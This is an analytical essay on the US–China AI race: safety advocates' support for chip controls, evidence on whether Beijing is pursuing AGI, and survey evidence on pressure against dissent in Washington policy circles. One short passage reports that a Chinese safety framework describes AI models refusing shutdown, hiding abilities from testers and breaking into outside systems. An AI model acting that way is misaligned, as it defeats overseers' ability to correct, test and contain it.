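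Some safety advocates agree that China matters but think America can act on safety without waiting for a bigger lead. *Astral Codex Ten's Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, supports preserving the advantage in computing power. It points out that the leading safety bills of that year centred on a few requirements, such as making the biggest companies disclose how their models are supposed to behave. Rules like that would reduce any lead only slightly. 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, which weakens the case against America slowing down. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could pace AI development alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model.

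Like the hawks, these writers cite China's dependence on American technology, but they use it to argue for slowing down now. Their figures may not be independent. 80,000 Hours and the ChinaTalk article on a slowdown both put America's computing power at about 16 times China's and the gap between the two countries' models at six or seven months, so a correction to either figure could weaken both arguments.

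Other critics on AI safety forums reject the goal of American dominance. Some argue that China would respond by arming faster, and that a temporary lead might tempt Washington to use force while it lasted. Others doubt that any government, including America's, could be trusted with so much power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a more moderate position. It presents a fairly pessimistic view of both domestic regulation and international restraint, though less so of regulation, and acknowledges that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

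Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, raises the most fundamental objection to the alliance in *The Race to What?*. He accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Hawks would gain the most from a lead if AI were that powerful, but safety advocates would also have the most reason to fear building it.

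### Conformity, bargain or independent arrival

Safety advocates disagree openly, which is evidence against strong conformity among them. More than 1,000 lab employees signed a request for international pacing, though signing with that many colleagues takes less courage than objecting alone. If Amodei did keep quiet for years about wanting America to stay ahead, he may have been avoiding disapproval from a safety community that disliked talk of racing. In that case, social pressure would have worked against the racing consensus.

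The alliance could also be a bargain in which each side supports what the other wants. So far the hawks have gained much more from it. They won respected technical allies for chip controls, while Trump attacked Amodei's call to slow down. Trump and Amodei do agree on keeping China behind, as NDTV notes, but the hawks already held that position. A real bargain would require the hawks to say what they would give in return, such as support for mandatory pacing once the US lead reached a stated size.

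Some of the apparent agreement may also come from how advocates argue. A safety advocate who thinks the race is a mistake can still tell a hawk that anyone who wants to win it should stop selling chips to China. This isn't dishonest, but readers who take it as an endorsement will overestimate how many people support the race.

The origins of the policy are fairly consistent with hawks and safety advocates having reached it independently. Alan Estevez of BIS supported the 2022 controls for military reasons, and Amodei's four steps make sense without any influence from hawks. Since then, the two groups' ideas have mixed through people like Chhabra and through shared funders. The controls also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Even if the two groups had reached their views completely independently, their agreement would support only the controls. It would not confirm that a lead would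 make AI safer, since hawks may simply want to weaken China's army, or that Beijing is racing to AGI, since safety advocates may simply want more time.

Asking supporters of the controls Qian's question, individually and in private, could help to separate these explanations. Each would say how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable and how many months of that lead they would give up. People who had worked out the policy for themselves should be able to give figures and explain them. In a bargain, the hawks' figure would be a promise that safety advocates could hold them to. If most people could say only that a bigger lead is better, they may have taken the policy from those around them or never thought about what happens after the chips are cut off.

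## Comparing China specialists with technologists on Chinese intentions

The argument for a large US lead over China is much stronger if China's government is trying to reach AGI first. China specialists read Chinese policy documents and talk to people in the country's AI industry, and several of the best known doubt that it is. Technologists such as Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner know how AI models improve, and they expect China to compete for the most powerful systems once its leaders see what is at stake.

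The specialists are mostly describing what the government wants now, while the technologists are predicting what it will do later. Both could be right.

### What the Chinese documents contain

Transformer calls the AI+ initiative of August 2025 China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is mainly about adoption. It sets penetration targets for smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The State Council also wants AI used in crop breeding, elder care, public tendering and dozens of other activities. Transformer notes that the document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

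Two passages could still be read as evidence of a race. The State Council wants breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and wants officials to get better at using AI for national security. An AGI project would probably need such clusters, but so would a country that planned to put AI agents in most of its businesses.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). In EUCLERA's English translation, the planners encourage work on several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". They give no date or budget for general AI and name no agency to lead it. In a separate box on brain science, they promise to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", alongside new treatments for brain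 diseases. They also order feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters.

Chinese planners order a mobilisation in this plan, but they don't list general AI among its priorities. They promise "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

Readers disagree about what the five-year plan's half-sentence on general AI means. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, took it as a national goal, though its author suspected that the planners didn't understand what they had written. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, read it as a sign of restraint in her contribution to a DigiChina forum of specialists, *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). She points out that the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention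 AGI. In her view, Beijing thinks general AI is worth exploring over several years but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a system with many uses. Americans usually use "AGI" to mean a system as intelligent as a person. The Chinese term can cover both, so translating it as "AGI" may make a document sound more ambitious than its authors intended.

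The specialists agree less about the plan's tone. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. He also found talk of "fierce international competition" and striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, describes an "all-in embrace" of AI. None of these descriptions implies that China is racing to AGI, because a government can invest heavily in AI and still care most about using it in factories and hospitals.

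### What the specialists conclude

Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. He sees the AI+ initiative as continuing that approach. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says China focuses on adoption because it is short of advanced chips and risk capital but has a strong industrial base, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, agrees that Chinese developers are racing, but says their goals are efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines.

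Graham Webster of Stanford, who helped translate the 2017 plan, finds little in Chinese discussion that resembles the American story of one lab reaching AGI and opening a new era. Samm Sacks of New America warns against treating China as a single actor with a single aim.

The specialists base their argument on China's computing infrastructure as well as on wording. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. A state project to build AGI by scaling up today's models would need such centralisation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes scattered data centres that compete for the same limited supply of AI chips. China is building a national network to share computing power. She explains that its purpose is to send work to underused data centres, whereas a frontier training run usually needs a very large number of closely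 connected chips.

Beijing has also made Chinese companies seek approval before they buy Nvidia's H200, even though Washington now allows the sales. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that none had yet been sold. Beijing would be unlikely to restrict these purchases if it thought computing power would soon decide a race to AGI, but it might if it expected a long contest and wanted a chip industry that Washington couldn't cut off.

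China's lack of a giant computing cluster is good evidence that it isn't running an American-style race, but weaker evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI by another route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that scaling up language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If the government backed their approach, an observer who only counted chips could miss it.

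The five specialists' agreement is also weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. They rely on many of the same documents, and all five appear in the same Transformer article, whose author argues that the race is overstated. But they base their judgements on texts that anyone can check, which isn't true of Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI programme.

### The case that China is racing

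ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, is a scripted debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. ChinaTalk therefore supplied both sides' arguments and picked the winner.

The Believer's most direct evidence comes from Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that "our destination is AGI". Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wants to lead the world and has spoken of research on superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal and has committed about $52 billion to computing infrastructure over three years. The Skeptic replies that others disagree, including Baidu's Robin Li, who says today's best AI is far from AGI.

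These statements show what some company leaders want. American lab leaders also pursued AGI for years before a congressional commission proposed a national project, so a country's labs can pursue AGI when its government doesn't.

As evidence about the state, the Believer cites a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, which stressed the development of 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). The Skeptic answers that a *People's Daily* article soon explained the term as AI that can do many tasks. The industry ministry then included it in a funding round, on a list of priorities that also included the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

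The two sides also disagree about the Bank of China's promise of a trillion yuan for AI. The Believer notes that every major ministry attended the launch, and that the bank's chairman called large models a pillar of national security. The Skeptic calculates that this is about $28 billion a year, spread across chips, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. State banks tend to prefer safe investments to research that might fail.

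The Believer says export controls on chips are why China has no giant clusters. The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters if someone had brought them together. This is probably the most useful disagreement in the dialogue because people can check its consequences. If the Believer is right, China should build very large clusters as soon as it has enough good chips, whereas if the Skeptic is right, much of the new supply should go to smaller data centres and commercial services.

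ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found no sign of a centralised national push. A reader who had taken part in unofficial US–China AI talks commented that he had met more sceptics than believers there. ChinaTalk also warned that the debate was a snapshot of early 2025.

Some of the Skeptic's figures are out of date. In 2025 the Skeptic could contrast Alibaba's planned spending of $17.5 billion a year with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean commentary from late 2026, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and that Tencent's had risen 176% in a year. American companies have also increased their spending, so the gap may not have closed, but it is no longer safe to argue that Chinese companies are unwilling to make very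 large bets on AI.

### Official statements in 2026

By September 2026, Chinese officials were writing about recursive self-improvement, which many American technologists expect to decide the race. That month, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its new safety framework under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control how fast and in what direction it develops.

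The earlier frameworks were more tentative. The first, in 2024, said only that a future AI might copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. The 2026 version also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke into outside systems.

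In its framework, TC260 still calls the promotion of AI development the "first priority", and it lists foreign export controls among the risks to China's supply chain. So the framework is not a plan to race or to slow down. The Believer in the ChinaTalk dialogue would take it as support, arguing that people who fear losing control of AI must believe in very powerful AI. But people can believe in very powerful AI without racing to build it. Amodei fears losing control of AI and still wants his country to stay ahead, and Chinese leaders could hold both views too.

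More senior Chinese sources have made similar statements. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

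The same post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It seems to the author that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, an American who expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence and a Chinese executive trying to build AGI may have very different views of what is at stake.

Chinese agencies' measures still mostly concern control and adoption. In May three agencies ordered developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and regulators have begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents. At a press conference in early December, the industry ministry reported that more than 30% of large industrial companies were using AI. 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен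 интелект в Китай* adds that the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan set a target of more than a trillion by 2030, so China seems to have met it about four years early if officials still define the industry the same way. The ministry also plans to support research on brain-inspired AI, but it announced no goal for AGI.

### Secrecy, the military and a change of course

Public documents can't rule out a secret project. The harder such a project would be to hide, the more reassuring the lack of evidence is.

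Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Beijing is secretly racing to AGI, and that observers find nothing 95% of the time when there is no race. If a secret race would go unnoticed 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76), or about 7%. If it would go unnoticed 90% of the time, the chance only falls to about 19%. These numbers are made up, and the real ones depend on how many chips and how much power the project would need, which technologists can estimate, and on what American intelligence agencies can see.

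Military programmes are especially hard to judge from outside, and armed forces can want a lot of AI without wanting AGI. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues that a military mainly needs models it has tested and adapted to particular tasks. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model for operations in Iran because newer ones had not been certified. Evidence of Chinese military AI is therefore of little use in judging whether China wants AGI, unless it shows what kind of system the military wants.

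China's leaders could also change their minds quickly. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in the DigiChina forum that China's political system can align laws, permits and local trials faster than a democracy once leaders decide a sector is strategic. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones, although American companies started testing years earlier. Graylin thinks Chinese labs are mostly competing with one another to survive, but he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest at stake. The government has recently pushed some labs to optimise their models for Chinese chips before release.

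A new order wouldn't immediately produce chips or trained staff, though. The feasibility studies in the five-year plan might shorten the delay, since planners would already know where a very large cluster could go.

The government's past reactions give some idea of what it might do. After ChatGPT appeared, it wrote rules for generative AI, and Baidu had to wait months for permission to release its chatbot to the public. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang, but the policy that followed promoted wider use of large models. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. The same fear could lead Beijing to want equally powerful models. These responses concerned control, adoption and defence, but none of the three shocks was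 as large as a rival on the verge of AGI would be.

### What each group can answer

Technologists can help assess Chinese intentions by describing what a serious AGI project would look like, but they can't tell what a government wants from knowing how models scale. Their confidence about the technology can make their guesses about Beijing sound better informed than they are. China specialists can't learn from Party documents when AGI will arrive, and they would make the opposite mistake if they concluded that it is far away because Chinese officials don't seem worried about it.

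| Question | China specialists | Technologists |
|---|---|---|
| What has Beijing ordered and funded? | Can check documents and budgets | Usually rely on translations and summaries |
| What do officials mean by "general AI"? | Can compare how officials use the term | Have little to add |
| What would an AGI project need, and could it hide? | Can look for tenders and new agencies | Can estimate chips, power and staff, if they know the method |
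| How soon could AGI arrive? | Have no special knowledge | Are better placed, but disagree widely |
| Would Beijing race if AGI looked close? | Know how it reacted to earlier shocks | Know what signs its leaders would see |

The last question matters most for the technologists' argument. Neither group can answer it alone because each holds facts the other needs, which makes it a likely place for a hidden profile. Debates about China's capabilities don't help much either. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* disputes popular beliefs about China's talent and electricity, but those beliefs are about what China could do, not what its government is trying to do.

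The specialists have a modest track record on a related question. In 2017 Webster and Paul Triolo expected private companies to lead Chinese AI regardless of what state planners did. DeepSeek's rise fits that forecast, since Graylin writes that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew much about the company's innovations beforehand. But one good forecast doesn't show that the specialists would notice a change in the Chinese leadership's aims.

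### Whether the specialists were heard

One way to check is to count how many of the people who wrote an influential report or testified at a hearing have spent their careers working mainly on China.

The National Security Commission on AI had no China specialists among its 15 members. Five had held senior posts at Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, two were technology investors, five came from universities or research institutes, and three were former officials. Transformer calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders". But these figures exclude its staff and the experts it consulted. One member, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET, which translates Chinese policy documents, so the commission could draw on that expertise. Its main claim, that China was a committed competitor in AI, also didn't require a specialist to establish.

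Aschenbrenner's essay is a clearer case, because its argument depends on what the Communist Party will do. Its only author was an AI researcher.

All four witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing on "winning the AI race" were executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. They could explain what American companies needed to build faster, but none was an expert on whether Beijing was racing to AGI. China specialists testify at some of the many hearings Congress holds on China, so this hearing doesn't show that senators never heard from them.

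Unlike the others, the US-China commission had expertise on China, which is its whole subject. Its members in 2024 included Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton professor who has written books about American policy towards China. The commission still recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI without any evidence of a Chinese one, so including specialists isn't enough if nobody asks them to test the premise that China is racing.

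Sheehan and his colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar say that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race, so at least some officials consult specialists. But the question presupposes a race, and a specialist who only answers it doesn't get to explain what China is trying to do. The specialists' view has also reached the political press. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on the news site Axios that Chinese officials are focused on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

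### What a Chinese state race would look like

ChinaTalk said that a radical centralisation of resources or a new tone in public statements could signal a change. The table adds other possible signals and compares each with the situation in 2026.

| Observation that would suggest a race | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A central document makes AGI a goal, with a date, a budget and a lead agency | The five-year plan has half a sentence on general AI and none of these |
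| The state takes chips from many users for one project | Data centres are scattered, but planners are studying ultra-large clusters |
| Officials order rival labs to pool their staff and models | Labs compete, though the state has pushed some towards Chinese chips |
| Beijing tries to get every advanced chip it can | Companies have needed its approval to buy the H200 |
| Regulators exempt frontier labs from licensing and safety reviews | Regulators are adding rules, especially for AI agents |
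| Labs stop releasing models and research on state orders | National policy promotes open-source AI |
| Leaders tell the Party that AGI will decide the balance of power | Xi stresses human control, and *Qiushi* warns of danger |

Shifts in chips and staff should count for more than statements, because Beijing would have to give something up to make them. A government that only wanted a strong AI industry would have little reason to take chips away from its most successful companies. Changes in what labs publish are harder to interpret. Alibaba might stop releasing its models to make more money, and regulators might restrict releases because they fear misuse. The evidence would be stronger if several of these changes happened within a short period and there were signs that the same officials had ordered them.

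## Measuring the cost of dissent in Washington

People who doubt the race with China may keep quiet because they could lose a job, a grant or their reputation by speaking up. The best evidence on this is a 2023 survey of American foreign policy professionals, in which about a fifth said that they or their colleagues had felt pressure over their views on China, mostly to sound tougher. But the survey found no general tendency to hide views. The public record contains many accusations of helping Beijing but little proof that anyone lost a post for doubting the race.

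### How a public majority can differ from a private one

The economist Timur Kuran uses "preference falsification" to mean misrepresenting one's views because of social pressure. Merely staying silent is self-censorship. Either can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which each doubter thinks she is nearly alone.

Suppose 100 analysts work on AI policy. Forty believe that America must win a race with China, and 60 doubt it. Fifteen of the doubters say so, and the other 45 publicly claim to agree that America must win. An observer counts 85 supporters and 15 critics. Each silent doubter sees the same count and concludes that about 85% of the field disagrees with her, when 60% shares her doubts. In an information cascade, by contrast, the 45 would believe what they were saying.

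Kuran also explained how such a majority can vanish. Suppose the first silent doubter would speak once 16 people had spoken, the next once 17 had, and so on up to 60. With 15 open critics, no one else speaks. If the most cautious doubter then retires and says what she thinks, there are 16 critics, so the first silent doubter speaks, then the next, until all 60 have spoken. Public support falls from 85 to 40 although nobody has changed their mind. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why so few people foresaw the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989.

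### Agreement in Congress, among the public and among experts

Congress looks close to unanimous on China. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A month later it voted 419 to 0 to condemn China for flying a surveillance balloon over the United States. After the committee's first hearing, the CNN host Fareed Zakaria called Washington's consensus on China a classic example of groupthink.

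Members cast these votes in public, so the totals are a poor measure of their private doubts. One policy professional described being harsh on China as "a no-lose proposition" for anyone running for office. Another, with inside knowledge of the committee, said its members disagreed a good deal over what to recommend.

The public is more divided than Congress and has become less hostile to China. *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports Pew surveys showing that 27% of Americans had a favourable view of China in March 2026, up from 14% in 2023. The share who call China an enemy fell from 42% in 2024 to 28% in January 2026. The January figure was 44% among Republicans and 14% among Democrats, and Republicans under 50 were much less likely than older Republicans to call China an enemy.

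According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China in July 2025, up from 40% a year earlier. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, cites another poll with a similar result.

Technology is a partial exception. In the Chicago Council's survey, 68% supported banning sales of sensitive high-tech products to China, including majorities of both parties, and 58% called keeping America's technological edge a very important goal. But Democratic support for the ban had dropped from 78% to 56% in a year. A politician who backs chip controls still has most voters on her side, unlike one who treats China as an enemy.

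For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex surveyed people at 102 American think tanks and other non-governmental organisations between August and October 2023. About 86% had an unfavourable view of China, but respondents were split on what to do about it. The table shows answers from the half of the sample that took the survey anonymously, weighted to match the politics of the Washington area.

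| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 93% |
| Engagement with China was a failure in the long run | 28% | 43% |
| Without rapid action to contain China, US and allied security will be in jeopardy | 34% | 43% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan against an invasion | 57% | 24% |
| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78% | 13% |

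None of these questions is about AI, so the table can't show how many experts privately doubt the AI race. Only 6.3% of the people contacted took part, and 73% of the 495 who did leaned Democratic. Weighting can correct for party but not for whatever else made these people willing to answer.

### The attacks on Senator Sanders

On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, hosted a discussion at the Capitol about the danger AI poses to humanity. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that two Chinese academics joined online: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sanders called for the United States and China to cooperate on regulating AI.

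The attacks on Sanders began before the event. Fox News wrote that he was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll wrote in the conservative Daily Wire that Sanders was working with people closely linked to the Communist Party. According to Transformer, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, the advocacy group funded by Meta, said that Chinese propaganda was aimed at stopping Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

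The harshest remark came from Rick Crawford, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, who reportedly said on Fox Business that Sanders was a threat to national security. The source is Particle News, a site that summarises other outlets' stories. It added that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach.

Some of the criticism was fair, since Xue's committee answers to a Chinese ministry and listeners could reasonably want to know that when judging what he said. But calling the host a security threat gives no reason to think he was wrong about AI.

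Critics attacked Sanders, but none of these accounts shows that anyone punished him. Punishment would mean taking something away, such as a committee seat, a grant, a job or a security clearance. Sanders depends on Vermont's voters, and he dismissed the criticism. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes his reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that congressional staff made up much of the audience, so fear did not keep those staff away.

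Transformer notes that the week after the panel, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had criticised Sanders for talking to Chinese experts about AI about a week earlier. On 11 May Sanders welcomed the plan, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. Although events had moved in Sanders's direction, an analyst with less job security might still conclude that it is safer to let someone senior talk to Chinese experts first.

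### What policy professionals report

Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. About 22% said yes. People with the least confrontational views were about twice as likely to say so as those with the most confrontational ones (34% compared with 16%). Women, Asian respondents and Black respondents also reported pressure more often. Of the 75 or so people who described an example, 60 wrote about pressure to be more critical of China.

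The survey also included an experiment in which half the respondents had to type in their names at the start and the other half stayed anonymous. If people were hiding softer views, those who gave their names should have sounded more hawkish. The two groups showed no clear difference across the whole sample. But among people who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more hawkish by a quarter to half a point on several five-point questions.

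Cerny and Truex call the result for the pressured group exploratory. They asked about pressure at the end of the survey, after respondents had given or withheld their names, so the request for a name could have affected who reported feeling pressure. Some people also quit when asked for a name, and those with friendlier views of China seem to have been more likely to quit. Cerny and Truex think this hid part of the effect, but it could also make the named group look tougher on China without anyone changing an answer. The experiment may also understate how much people change their answers in front of a boss or a congressional committee, because only the researchers would see the names.

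These figures put a rough limit on how much falsification could distort a consensus. Suppose that 85% of a group publicly supports a view, and that the people who reported pressure, and only they, were doubters pretending to agree. Private support would then be 63%. Also counting the 7% to 9% who declined to answer the question about pressure as pretending would lower it to about 54%. So pressure on this scale could make a modest majority look overwhelming, but it couldn't make a minority view appear to have 85% support. The limit fails if many people hide their views without admitting to pressure. It could also be different for AI, where careers may depend more on a few labs and funders.

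The interviews and written comments describe the pressure in more detail, but they are anonymous anecdotes that outsiders can't check. One respondent said superiors at a think tank had suggested rewording a paper to make China seem more threatening, but the author refused. Another interviewee said a boss had censored a piece for being too critical of current China policy. Someone else had been warned not to look like a "panda-hugger". One person spoke up less because colleagues assumed anyone with a balanced view must be in "Beijing's pocket". Several Chinese Americans said people questioned their loyalty, and one interviewee had received death threats from members of the public.

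Cerny and Truex found that direct censorship was unusual. More often, people opened with the threat from China so that officials would listen to the rest. Some avoided the word "engagement" in front of Congress. One interviewee guessed that colleagues exaggerate their hawkishness by about two points on a ten-point scale, and called this "hawkflation". If many people do this, listeners will overestimate how hawkish the field is, even though hardly anyone has lied about a policy.

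Cerny and Truex suspect that this has produced some pluralistic ignorance, though they say it is hard to prove. The two people their interviewees mentioned most were Mike Gallagher, the select committee's first chair, and Matthew Pottinger, who wrote the chip-controls op-ed with Dario Amodei. Both are far more hawkish than the typical respondent.

### Obstacles for people with China experience

An older survey supports the complaint about labels. For *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (2021), Berris, Costigan and colleagues heard from 82 universities, think tanks and other non-profits in December 2020. They concluded that hawkish narratives had made it harder to express balanced views without seeming too friendly to China.

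The same survey gives little sign that funding for China work was shrinking. Half of the programmes said their budgets had grown over the previous three to five years, and only 15% had seen cuts. Some attributed this growth to rising government interest in China. Funders could still be biased in what they support. One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees said that funders look for influence, which goes to people on good terms with policymakers, but this is one person's account.

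Firm evidence on security clearances is even harder to find. Applicants have to list foreign contacts and travel, so someone who has lived in China has more to explain, whatever she thinks about AI. Two interviewees had accepted that they would never work in government because of their views or earlier jobs, but their expectation doesn't show that anyone had turned them down. There seems to be no public count of people who lost a clearance or a government job over their China experience.

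The government imposed penalties through the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. Berris and colleagues describe it as targeting Chinese researchers and academics. Prosecutors were looking for espionage and undisclosed ties to China, so the cases are weak evidence that Washington punishes opinions. But they could have discouraged the contacts that specialists need to find out what Beijing wants from AI. China has also made such contacts riskier. It detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, in 2018, and some of the specialists surveyed feared for their safety there.

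### Evidence that dissent is affordable

Many critics of the race have kept good jobs. The specialists who doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI work at Carnegie, Brookings, New America and Stanford. Interviewees who rejected the word "groupthink" pointed to partisan fights over China in Congress and to debates in *Foreign Affairs*, the field's best-known magazine. Others named Jessica Chen Weiss and Ryan Hass as prominent critics of the dominant view. Many frontier-lab employees also signed the July letter about pacing AI.

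An outsider would expect to see the established critics, however, because people who gave up or never got hired don't appear on think-tank websites. Nearly all the senior people Cerny and Truex interviewed felt little pressure, while younger ones often worried about future government jobs.

The dispute over chip sales shows that people can openly contest a major part of China policy. In January 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published an article in which Chris McGuire criticised the administration's new chip export policy from the hawkish side, calling it "strategically incoherent and unenforceable".

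In early 2026, the pressure within the Trump administration seems to have fallen on China hawks. Drezner (2026), in *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks*, quotes a Politico report that officials had been ordered not to disturb the truce with Beijing before Trump's trip there. A former Trump official told Politico that they were "all walking on eggshells" and that Bessent was enforcing the truce. The sources were anonymous, but the report suggests that the risk of voicing an opinion depends partly on what the president wants at the time. In September 2026 Washington opened a dialogue on AI with Beijing, which made it harder to call such talks disloyal. In *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, a critic complains that the summit produced little of substance on AI.

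Most of this debate is about how to compete with China. One interviewee said that people argue over the size of the arms package for Taiwan but not over whether to abandon Taiwan, and described some Quincy Institute staff as "socially marginalized". It is clearly safe to argue about which chips to sell, but nobody has measured whether it is equally safe to say that there is no AI race to win.

### The hawks' account

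Hawks say they reached their view by watching China. For decades the United States tried to draw China into the international system through trade and diplomacy, a policy known as engagement. Hawks argue that Beijing took the benefits and became more repressive at home, more protectionist in trade and more aggressive towards its neighbours. J. Michael Waller of the Center for Security Policy applies this argument to AI in the Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025). He cites China's limits on rare-earth exports, its theft of American technology and its lead in building AI-powered drones. He also writes that Xi has been building a "superweapon", but gives no source.

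Hawks can also say that they once suffered for dissenting. Two of Cerny and Truex's interviewees recalled that people who distrusted Beijing were marginalized in the free-trade era. If they were right, the engagement consensus shows that Washington can agree on a China policy for years while dismissing its critics. But it doesn't show that the present consensus is better tested, since the people who overturned the old one could have become just as dismissive of their own critics.

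David McCourt, a sociologist whose work Cerny and Truex summarise, describes the end of engagement partly as a change of personnel. After the 2016 election, established supporters of engagement lost influence, and advisers they had kept at the margins took over. If Chinese conduct drove the change, many people who stayed in their jobs should have changed their minds, whereas if turnover drove it, new people should account for most of the difference. Both probably happened, and dated statements by people who served before and after 2016 could show how much each contributed.

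Experts disagreed during Trump's first term about the main cause of confrontation with China. In CSIS's *Survey Findings* from that period, 24% of American thought leaders named his administration's policies, 15% named China's military and foreign policy, and 14% named Xi's authoritarian style. Attitudes towards engagement also remain more mixed than the way people talk about it suggests. In the 2023 survey, more professionals said engagement had not failed than said it had, even though some now avoid the word.

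### Ways to measure the pressure

| Method | What it could show | Whether anyone has tried it on US China policy professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | What people believe in private | Yes, in 2023, but not about the AI race |
| Named against anonymous answers | Whether people sound tougher when identified | Yes, in the same survey |
| List experiment | How many hold a view they won't admit to | Apparently not |
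| Estimates of colleagues' views | Pluralistic ignorance | Apparently not |
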